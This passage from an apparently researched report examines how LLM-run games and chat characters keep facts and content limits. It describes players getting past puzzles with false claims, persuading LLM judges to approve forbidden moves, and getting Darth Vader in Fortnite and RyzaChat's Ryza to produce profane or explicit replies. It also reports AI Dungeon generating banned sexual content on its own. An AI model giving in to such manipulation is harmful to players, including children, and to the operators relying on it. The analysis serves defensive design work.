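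Everyone finished both scenarios. The researchers read every turn and found 30 mistakes in the models' proposals. They also found eight cases where the proposal was right but the program couldn't carry out what the player meant. They don't report how many turns they read, so the counts don't give an error rate.

Half of the models' mistakes came from using a name for an object that the program didn't recognize. In one scenario, a girl has to bring her pet turtle to the kitchen, and the turtle's description mentions the name she calls it. Players used that name, and the model sometimes copied it into its proposed move. The program then rejected the move, which kept its record correct but blocked a reasonable action.

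Seven of the other eight cases happened because the program always moved items before it moved the player. A player who tried to carry the turtle to the kitchen and put it down there would drop it before leaving.

Other systems translate the player's text with less computation but also less precision. In *Towards Self-Evolving Narrative Systems*, Sun, Shao and colleagues (2026) describe a game that scores how similar the text is to each of its prepared scenes and moves to the best match if it scores at least 0.70. They acknowledge that similar wording can hide different intentions, so the method can't always distinguish a refusal from a postponement. In the castle, a player who writes that they will accuse the steward after supper could trigger the accusation immediately. Ma and colleagues guard against a related mistake by telling the model that tracks plot steps not to count intentions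 or plans as events.

### Solving a riddle by claiming to have solved it

In PAYADOR's other scenario, a prison cell opens when the player solves a riddle. The program stored the answer and included it in its prompt to the model, but the model still accepted wrong answers from two of the eight players and proposed opening the cell. The program then opened it because it never compared the player's answer with the stored one.

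The same weakness appears in IVIE (Vaucher, Silveira and colleagues, 2026), a system built on PAYADOR in which the model also invents the world. Eight people each played two generated worlds, and every world was supposed to have four locations, four items, two characters and one puzzle. In three of the 16 worlds, players got past a puzzle by claiming to have solved it, although they had given a wrong answer or none.

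This resembles the claim about the tower key, and it worked because opening the passage didn't depend on a fact that only a correct answer could change. Nobody had planned it as an attack. Vaucher and colleagues don't say how many players tried it, so the success rate of such claims may be higher than three in 16.

According to Vaucher and colleagues, strict checks restrict what the model can invent, while loose ones let players skip the puzzles. For a locked door, a strict check barely limits the model, since the program can require (player, has, key) and still leave the description to the model. Riddles are harder to check because players can word a correct answer in many ways. Strict checks can also block good ideas. One of PAYADOR's players avoided the locked door by reaching the garden through a window mentioned in the scene's description.

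Before play begins, IVIE's program also checks that the player can reach every location and achieve the goal. Players completed all eight worlds that the model invented freely, but only four of the eight based on their favourite films. In two of the four failures, the world included an item the player needed, but the item had no location, and the program's checks missed this. In the third, the player correctly asked a character for an item, but the model never proposed the transfer. The fourth session stopped when the researchers reached their usage limit for the model.

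### When the model writes the preconditions too

STORY2GAME has a model write missing actions during play, including their preconditions and effects. Zhou and colleagues tested it on 90 unplanned actions that a model suggested, such as folding a map. For about 80% of them, the generated code ran and a player could meet the preconditions. The researchers judged that about 60% also had the effects a person would expect.

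So roughly a quarter of the working actions did the wrong thing. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a player who drops a bag. If the new action marks the bag as dropped but leaves it in the player's inventory, the program will apply that mistake just as it would a correct rule, and the bag will follow the player from room to room.

The system turned 32 generated stories into games, and every planned action worked in 24 of them. The most common fault was that the model used two names for one object, such as "key" and "metallic key".

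None of these tests involved hostile players, who could use new actions to get around a setting constraint. If an action requires an object that doesn't exist, STORY2GAME creates it and puts it in a random location. In the castle, a player who wanted to read the letter in the dark chapel might cause the system to create an electric torch. An author who wrote every action could rule this out.

The method could also let the claim about the key succeed. Clerc and colleagues describe a manager that has the model write a new action when the player's text matches no existing one, as the generative manager discussed earlier does. It looks for a match only among actions that are possible at that moment. "Take the key" isn't possible in the courtyard, so the system might treat the claim as a request for a new action. If the model gave that action no precondition except being in the courtyard, the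 program would approve it and record that the player had the key. A safer design would write a new action only when no matching action exists, and refuse when one exists but its preconditions aren't met.

Clerc and colleagues ran 100 sessions with each of three managers, using GPT-5 mini as an ordinary player. All three managers checked the preconditions of every change. The basic manager completed 52% of its stories and accepted 44% of the player's proposals unchanged. A version that searched for new events whenever the story got stuck completed 80% of its stories but accepted only 27% of proposals unchanged. The manager that let characters act on their own accepted 68% of proposals but kept almost none of the author's plot. Consistent facts are therefore not enough to keep a story on its intended course, even with a cooperative player.

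### When another model does the checking

In *CriticaLLM*, a program keeps the map and everyone's position and health, but the judge, the second model described earlier, still decides whether each move reaches the game master.

This is the only one of the four systems whose designers planned a test with hostile input. In that persuasion test, the judges accepted 8% to 22% of forbidden moves.

One of the forbidden moves was opening a chest from two squares away. The program already stores the positions of the player and the chest, so it could calculate the distance itself, and flattery wouldn't change the result. A judge is more useful for questions that can't be answered from stored numbers, such as whether an action suits the theme, but it can get these wrong too, as it did with the arrow and the ghost.

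| System | What the program keeps | When the check happens | Test | Hostile input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAYADOR | Places, items, characters, puzzles | After the model proposes a change | 8 players, two scenarios | None planned |
| IVIE | The same, in a generated world | While building the world and after each proposal | 8 players, 16 worlds | None planned, but some players made false claims |
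| STORY2GAME | Places, items, characters and their properties | Before an action runs | 90 unplanned actions | None |
| CriticaLLM | Map, positions, health | Before the game master receives the player's text | 9 players, plus the persuasion test | Eleven kinds of persuasion |

The tests measured different things, so they can't show which system is most reliable. To find out, an operator would have to run the same false claims through each system.

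### Prose that contradicts the record

The narrator can receive the correct facts and still write something else, as happened with Captain Dallas in the *Alien* story. Six of the nine people who played CriticaLLM said the narration tended not to match the map.

PAYADOR makes such contradictions more likely because it has the model propose changes and write a short narration in the same reply, before the program has checked anything. If the program then rejects the turtle's move, the narration may already describe the turtle on the kitchen floor. The system does write a new description from the updated facts when the player enters a place. Góngora and colleagues did not count how often the narration contradicted the recorded facts.

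An operator can avoid this by running the check first, then sending the model the approved result to narrate. The model could still add a key to the scene by mistake. For important facts, the program can print its own line under the prose, such as a list of what the player is carrying. The player would then see that the key isn't on the list, though the prose would still contradict it.

Checking the prose automatically is harder. A program would first need a model to extract the facts from each passage, and that model could misread them. In a mystery, characters may also lie. If the steward falsely says the key is at the bottom of the well, the passage doesn't contradict the program's record, because the record describes the castle and not what people claim about it.

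### Facts that nobody stored

If a player claims that the cook confessed yesterday, a program that records only places and objects can't check the claim, so the narrator may accept it. PAYADOR stores no past conversation. In one session, a player asked for "the other hammer", and the model couldn't tell which of two hammers they meant.

IVIE tries to fill this gap with a searchable memory. It saves every turn and gives the narrator the three past turns most similar to the current one. In one session, a character robbed on turn 17 brought up the robbery on turn 44. But the memory sometimes led the narrator to present puzzles from earlier in the game as if they were current.

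CriticaLLM instead attaches notes to squares on the map. If a player breaks a chest, the system saves a note there and shows it to the narrator when someone comes near. Both methods remind the model of what happened, but the program doesn't enforce the reminders.

A stricter policy is to treat anything missing from the record as false. PAYADOR's program did this when a player tried to use an undeclared item. The rule would stop players from introducing light bulbs, but it would also reject harmless inventions such as the grandfather's ring. The operator has to decide what kinds of things players may add.

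### Would players notice tighter control?

In *Symbolically Scaffolded Play*, Figueiredo and Elumeze (2025) studied a detective game in which players speak aloud to three characters, all voiced by GPT-4o. One version gave the characters detailed instructions on their traits, behaviour and background, while the other gave them only brief descriptions of their roles. Ten people played both versions for about 30 minutes each without knowing which was which, and half played the detailed version first.

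After each session, the players answered 28 questions about the game. Their average ratings were 4.28 out of 5 for the tight version and 4.07 for the loose one. After correcting for the number of questions, the researchers found no reliable difference on any of them.

A study of ten players can detect a very large difference but easily misses a moderate one. If each player had simply chosen a favourite, at least nine of the ten would have had to choose the same version for the result to count as reliable by the usual statistical standard. Even if 70% of all players preferred the tight version, a sample of ten would reach that threshold only about 15% of the time. Ratings contain more information than a single vote, but Figueiredo and Elumeze still say their results rule out only large differences and don't prove the versions equivalent.

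Both versions relied on instructions, and no program checked what the characters did, so the study also didn't test fact-keeping programs. The researchers didn't count broken rules, so the versions could have differed in consistency even if players gave them similar ratings.

In a follow-up, researchers compared the detailed instructions with a new version that selected relevant facts and character rules for each reply. They used scripted conversations, and GPT-4o rated the answers. The new version made the interviewer steadier but at least one suspect less varied. Scores for avoiding contradictions barely changed, going from 3.33 to 3.17 out of 4. Organising the facts in the instructions better therefore didn't clearly make the characters more consistent, though a language model's ratings are only weak evidence.

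### Why keys are easier than cruelty

A key suits this method because it is in one place at a time, the possible places form a short list and only a few actions can move it. The program can look up where the key is without interpreting any prose. It can track locked doors, coins and the number of guards at the gate the same way.

It is much harder for a program to determine whether a child comes to harm. Authored rules already miss harm that nobody has labelled, and more can be lost when the model translates the player's words into proposed changes. If the player describes barring the hayloft door and dropping a torch, the model might propose only that the door is now shut and the torch is on the floor. The program would approve both changes because they are accurate.

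The earlier remedy, letting the hayloft burn only when it is empty, would still work here if the model recognised the player's text as an attempt to start a fire. The author would also need similar conditions for the well, the battlements and every other danger in the castle.

As in planning systems, a working recipe for poison changes no recorded fact. PAYADOR's instructions also let the model answer a player's questions in the narration without proposing a change to the recorded facts, so if a player asks the steward how he made the poison, the program has nothing to reject.

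The operator therefore still needs an output filter for the prose, and the program's record could make that filter more accurate. "By morning the hayloft was ash" is harmless if the boy is in the kitchen, but not if he is in the loft. A filter that received his location from the record along with the passage could tell the difference.

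## What happened when real players tested these limits?

A company that opens an interactive story to the public has less control than researchers, who can choose who plays, which rules apply and when a test ends. The company may have to enforce a new rule within days on thousands of stories already under way, as Latitude, a Utah startup, had to in 2021 with its text adventure AI Dungeon.

### Open play on OpenAI's models

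Latitude launched the game in December 2019, using a text generator that OpenAI had released publicly. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), the game attracted 100,000 players that month. In July 2020, Latitude added GPT-3, a much stronger model that OpenAI sold as a service. OpenAI required most customers to use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but it didn't require this of Latitude.

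Even before GPT-3, some players complained that the model brought up sexual themes they hadn't asked for, and Latitude's co-founder Nick Walton acknowledged the problem within days of the launch. In the game's early months, players also reported that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. In Utah Business' *Latitude Games AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI generated content*, a reporter turned off the game's safe mode in her first session and began an adventure about a princess, which soon became extremely graphic.

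Latitude's early remedies targeted individual words. The optional safe mode removed the model's suggestions if they contained certain words. Some players found that this improved the erotic writing, because the model used more analogies and euphemisms. For a time in 2020, Latitude also automatically replaced the word "rape" with "respect".

In February 2021, Walton told Utah Business that the company cared more about helping players avoid content they disliked than about restricting what they wrote. That policy works for matters of taste, but not when a player wants something the operator has to forbid.

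### A filter built in a hurry

OpenAI and Latitude give different accounts of who noticed the forbidden content. OpenAI told Wired that its new monitoring system had found players typing words that led the game to generate sexual scenes involving children, and that it asked Latitude to act immediately. In *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude says it learned that players were publishing such stories and itself began the discussions with OpenAI. Both companies agreed that the content had to stop.

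Latitude says it could then either build its own filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's filters, which also blocked sex between adults and the fantasy violence that adventure games depend on. It feared that OpenAI would shut the game down if it did neither, so it built its own.

Latitude began testing the filter on 26 April 2021 without telling players. Some of them saw an error message saying that the AI didn't know what to say, and had to guess why. Latitude explained the test in a blog post the next day.

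By then, players were collecting examples of harmless text that the filter had blocked, including a mention of an eight-year-old laptop. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes a player's story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, which the filter flagged just after a swear word. In another of that player's stories, the game stopped a mother from hugging her children goodbye before work. Walton said these flags were errors.

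Players also posted text that the filter should have caught but didn't, so changing its threshold wouldn't have been enough.

Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes the first filter as a blocklist, and the examples fit that description. The rule concerned the combination of a child and a sexual scene. A story can easily mention either without the other, and searching for suspicious words doesn't reliably show whether the two are connected. A similar filter in the castle might block a mention of eight-year-old wine in the cellar.

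It also had to distinguish banned content from a great deal of permitted sexual content. A player who had found a security flaw in the game downloaded several hundred thousand stories created over four days in April. He analysed 188,000 of them and found that 31%, or about 58,000, contained words suggesting explicit sex. Most of those could have been within the rules. His figure is based only on the words used, so it doesn't show how many stories broke the rule about children.

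### Bans for text the players hadn't written

The first version of the system could ban players automatically, and Latitude admits that some bans were mistakes. Even when the system detects a violation correctly in a shared story, it may still be unclear who is at fault, because the narrator model writes much of the text.

Community members discovered that Latitude had fine-tuned its model on stories that included unsafe content. Latitude removed those stories and trained a new model, but then found that OpenAI's base model, which it couldn't change, had also been trained on unsafe data. The game therefore kept producing forbidden passages by itself, and the system banned some players for passages they hadn't written.

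Latitude could have prevented part of this by reading its training data before using it. An operator that fine-tunes a narrator on a large collection of amateur fiction takes the same risk, however carefully it words its instructions. Banning players is hard to justify unless the operator records who wrote each sentence and a person reviews the case. In AI Dungeon, however, that review meant someone had to read a private story.

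### Who reads a private story?

Latitude's staff reviewed stories that the filter had flagged. The company said that reviewers would stop reading if a flag seemed wrong, but might look through the player's other stories if it seemed right. Walton told Vice that staff looked at stories only in the very few cases that broke the rules, but a reviewer has to read at least part of a story to find out whether it does. When violations are rare, most of a filter's flags can be wrong, in which case reviewers will mostly be reading stories by players who broke no rules.

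Many players had treated the game as a private place to write. One told Vice that they used it to work through their own experience of sexual abuse as a child, because they could pause or edit a scene whenever they needed to. The filter was designed to detect this subject, so this player, who perhaps had the best reason to write about it, was among the most likely to have their writing read by a stranger.

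Latitude says that OpenAI required it to review stories by hand, and that Latitude failed to tell players clearly what was going on. Latitude later agreed with players that the reviews invaded their privacy.

A second group of people was reading stories without Latitude's knowledge. On 27 May 2021, the company learned that someone had posted about 100 pieces of text from AI Dungeon on the message board 4chan. Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a contractor at a firm called Taskup, which worked for OpenAI's data-labelling vendor. The contractor labelled text to help OpenAI better detect sexual content involving children. According to Latitude, OpenAI had included AI Dungeon stories in that material without permission.

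The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify a player. Nobody published it. Latitude believes the player may have typed real names and places into a story. Latitude took some time to tell its players about the leak and calls the delay a mistake, which it blames on unnecessary legal advice and OpenAI's requirement to approve its announcements.

The leak came from work on a filter, so Latitude couldn't have prevented it just by ending its own reviews. If a classifier's training examples come from real games, somebody has to read them. Anthropic's developers avoided much of this reading by having a language model generate examples for their classifiers. That is a poor solution for sexual content involving children, because it would mean producing the text the rule is meant to prevent. An operator that needs real examples can at least ask players for permission, remove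 names and limit who sees the text.

The security flaw was a separate problem. Latitude says in *2021 API Vulnerability* that the person who reported the flaw had accessed its systems between 15 and 19 April. Private stories had therefore reached at least one outsider before the new filter was switched on. Latitude fixed the flaw promptly but again took too long to tell players.

### The cost to Latitude, and its new approach

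According to Utah Business, the game's rating in Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6 within about three weeks of the filter's launch. Moderators of an unofficial chat server had to close it temporarily so they could sleep. A rival called NovelAI hadn't yet released even an early test version, but its chat server gained more than 6,000 members in a few days.

These figures show how angry players were, but not which decision angered them most, because the filter's mistakes, the human reviews, the unannounced test and the news of the security flaw all came within a few days of each other. Some players were also deliberately driving the rating down. Several of those who spoke to reporters accepted that Latitude had to exclude sexual content involving children, but objected to how it did so.

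In August 2021, Latitude stopped its manual reviews and announced a new arrangement with OpenAI. If a player's text triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would now send it to one of Latitude's own models instead of refusing to continue. Latitude said in the announcement, which Techdirt quotes, that this would mean fewer incorrect flags and would free players from filters stricter than its own policies. However, the replacement models ran more slowly.

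After this change, a false alarm made the player wait but no longer lost them the whole scene, though the filter was no more accurate. But text that OpenAI considered risky now went to a model outside OpenAI's control, so the protection for that text depended on Latitude's own safeguards.

### How AI Dungeon moderates now

Latitude no longer depends on a single model supplier, and it now separates private play from publishing. Its *How does content moderation work?* says that players cannot be flagged, suspended or banned for anything they do in an unpublished single-player story. The company instead limits what the model may write, with an absolute ban on content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children.

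For each line the player types, the game generates several possible replies. If one fails the filter, the player can receive another. If none passes, which Latitude says is rare, the player sees a message that explains what happened and suggests ways to continue. Nobody at the company reviews these cases. Latitude says in *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?* that its staff read players' text only with permission or when a player submits it as feedback.

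Players can also set their own limit. Latitude's *Managing content safety in AI Dungeon* explains that an outside company, Hive, gives the model's output a safety score, which the game compares with the level the player has chosen. The levels are Safe (the default), Moderate and Mature, which roughly match the American film ratings PG, PG-13 and R. Latitude introduced them after players complained that the old safe mode still let uncomfortable scenes through. Latitude says Hive deletes the text immediately, so the stories stay private from human readers, although Hive's software still processes them.

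This design addresses several of the failures of 2021. The model's mistakes no longer count against the player, and most false alarms go unnoticed. It also lets players decide matters of taste while keeping one limit they can't switch off.

Latitude's approach has two weaknesses. An adversarial player can keep trying without penalty, and because nobody reads the stories that reach the limit, the company gives up the most direct way of finding out what its filter misses. Latitude says players rarely have problems with its filters today, but gives no figures for blocked replies or missed violations.

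Published stories follow separate rules, Latitude's *Community Guidelines*, which sort them into four ratings. The Teen rating, for ages 13 and over, includes mysteries with suspense and danger and allows descriptions of injury without gore. The Mature rating, which starts at 17, has murder among its examples. The castle mystery, with its poisoned cook, might therefore be too strong for its author's intended audience.

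Neither rating would protect the page boy, because under the guidelines a rating doesn't restrict what can happen during play, and even a Teen story may include an injury. An operator with a specific rule about children would have to add its own check.

### Darth Vader in Fortnite

In May 2025, Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to its online game Fortnite. A language model wrote his replies, and the game spoke them in an AI recreation of the voice of James Earl Jones, the actor who had played him. Players soon got him to swear, and recordings spread online. Epic told reporters that it had released a fix within 30 minutes.

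Darth Vader's swearing broke both the setting and the ethical limits, because he is a formal, controlled villain and many of Fortnite's players are children. Epic could respond quickly because it ran the character on its own systems and didn't have to wait for players to install anything. Fixing one failure quickly doesn't show how well the character would resist the next attempt, since players can look for another way to get it to say the same words.

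### Ketchup in tenth-century China

*Where Winds Meet*, a martial arts game set in tenth-century China, came out worldwide in late 2025. Some of its minor characters are chatbots, and players can type anything to them. Kotaku describes a player who drew one into a mildly explicit sex scene, which the chatbot continued in character.

Others broke the setting with little or no pressure. GamingBolt's *What's the Deal With Where Winds Meet's NPC Chatbots?* mentions characters who recommended ketchup with meals, although the first recipe for tomato ketchup appeared in 1812. A character called Zhao believed the player's character was pregnant, then that they had died at 25. Researchers found the same kinds of error in their tests, both anachronisms and facts that changed for no reason.

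The damage was limited because these characters don't replace the main ones or affect the authored plot, so a player who persuades a villager of something false doesn't change the story. The castle's operator could do the same by using a model to generate the stable hands' dialogue and having an author write the steward's confession. The disadvantage is that the conversations hardly matter, and GamingBolt notes that many players use the characters just for fun.

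### A warning to the players of RyzaChat

RyzaChat lets players talk to Ryza, the heroine of a series of Japanese role-playing games. SpiralAI developed it with the series' publisher, Koei Tecmo, and they released it in Japan on 25 August 2026, as reported in Automaton West's *Atelier Ryza AI chat RPG surprise-launches in Japan after delay*.

SpiralAI warned players within three days. *Atelier Ryza AI Chat RPG devs issue warning against players* (Zotomayor, 2026) reports that the company confirmed some players had manipulated their messages to get replies that were explicit, harmful or out of character. It told them this broke the terms of service and said it would work with the authorities in serious cases. It also objected to players who had copied voice clips and artwork from the game.

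The game already had several layers of protection, which Multiplayer.it's *Troppo porno* describes:

- A first model, acting as game master, examines the player's text and removes inappropriate words.
- The model that plays Ryza receives what is left, and has instructions to avoid subjects foreign to her or her world.
- The system deletes replies that contain inappropriate expressions.
- It also keeps unsuitable content out of the character's memory.

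The last measure is useful because a breach that stays in memory makes the next one easier. But some players still got past the whole system. Three of the four layers check for unsuitable words or content, so a message that gets past the first layer may have a good chance of getting past the others too.

At the end of September, SpiralAI announced that an October update would add restrictions on what players can type. Zotomayor (2026), in *Atelier Ryza AI chatbot game developer to place restrictions on user inputs*, quotes the company's aim as protecting "the integrity of the character and series". The company plans to limit the subjects players can raise with Ryza and is considering a maximum message length. A length limit would make elaborate messages harder to write, but it wouldn't stop players from steering the conversation over many short turns. It would also affect honest players who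 like to write long replies.

It is too early to know how well the restrictions work. SpiralAI announced technical limits about a month after the warning, which suggests that the warning wasn't enough by itself.

### Why screenshots don't give a failure rate

One genuine recording of a failure is enough to prove that a game can fail, but it can't show how often, because the failure rate depends on the number of attempts. Twenty such recordings might come from 2,000 conversations, a failure rate of 1%, or from 20 million, a rate of one in a million. Operators know the number of conversations but rarely publish it alongside their failures.

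Players also choose what to share. A clip of a villain swearing is more popular than three hours of a steward staying in character, so failures look more common than they are. But some failures probably never become public, because players who wanted forbidden content and got it have good reason to keep quiet, and this makes failures look rarer.

SpiralAI says people have altered or invented screenshots to make RyzaChat appear to contain sexual material that it doesn't, and the company has begun asking websites to remove them. Because screenshots may be false, an operator that wants to investigate a complaint needs its own record of the conversation. AI Dungeon's current privacy rules make this difficult unless the player agrees.

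The cases are better evidence of the remedies' drawbacks. Even without an error rate, it is clear that a story about a mother is hard to write if she can't hug her children, and that a ban is unfair when the model wrote the offending passage. But the people who complain are also a selected group, so we can't estimate from the number of complaints what share of honest players a filter affected.

### What the operators changed

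The responses differ mainly in what they take away from players who weren't trying to break anything.

| Response | Example | Cost to honest players |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the failure | Fortnite, May 2025 | Little, if the patch is narrow |
| Block flagged text | AI Dungeon, April 2021 | Interrupted scenes |
| Ban players | AI Dungeon, 2021 | Losing access because of the model's text or a filter's mistake |
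| Send flagged text to another model | AI Dungeon, August 2021 | Slower replies |
| Prepare several replies and show one that passes | AI Dungeon now | An occasional error message |
| Warn players | RyzaChat, August 2026 | None during play |
| Limit what players may type | RyzaChat, planned for October 2026 | Some harmless subjects or long messages |
| Restrict which characters are allowed | Epic's conversation tool, 2026 | Some stories that nobody can make |
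| Replace open chat with structured stories | Character.AI, late 2025 | The freedom to type anything |

Warnings and bans target the player, so they work only if the operator can identify who caused the failure. They also leave the model as easy to break as before. Blocking or replacing a reply works no matter who caused the failure.

Epic's 2026 rules for its conversation tool, which lets creators put AI characters in their own Fortnite games, restrict the kinds of character a creator may build. A reviewer can check a character's description once, before anyone plays, which is far easier than checking every conversation. The restrictions reduce the number of risky situations, but a permitted character can still say something forbidden, as Darth Vader did.

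In October 2025, Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 the following month, after criticism of the effects such conversations could have on teenagers. It then offered them Stories, a guided format in which users direct the plot through choices.

Making players pick from a list of choices limits what an adversarial player can do, as menus did in older games, but a model that still writes the passages can also make mistakes. In the castle, a player who could only search the chapel or question the steward could not set fire to the hayloft or take a grandfather's ring out of a pocket.
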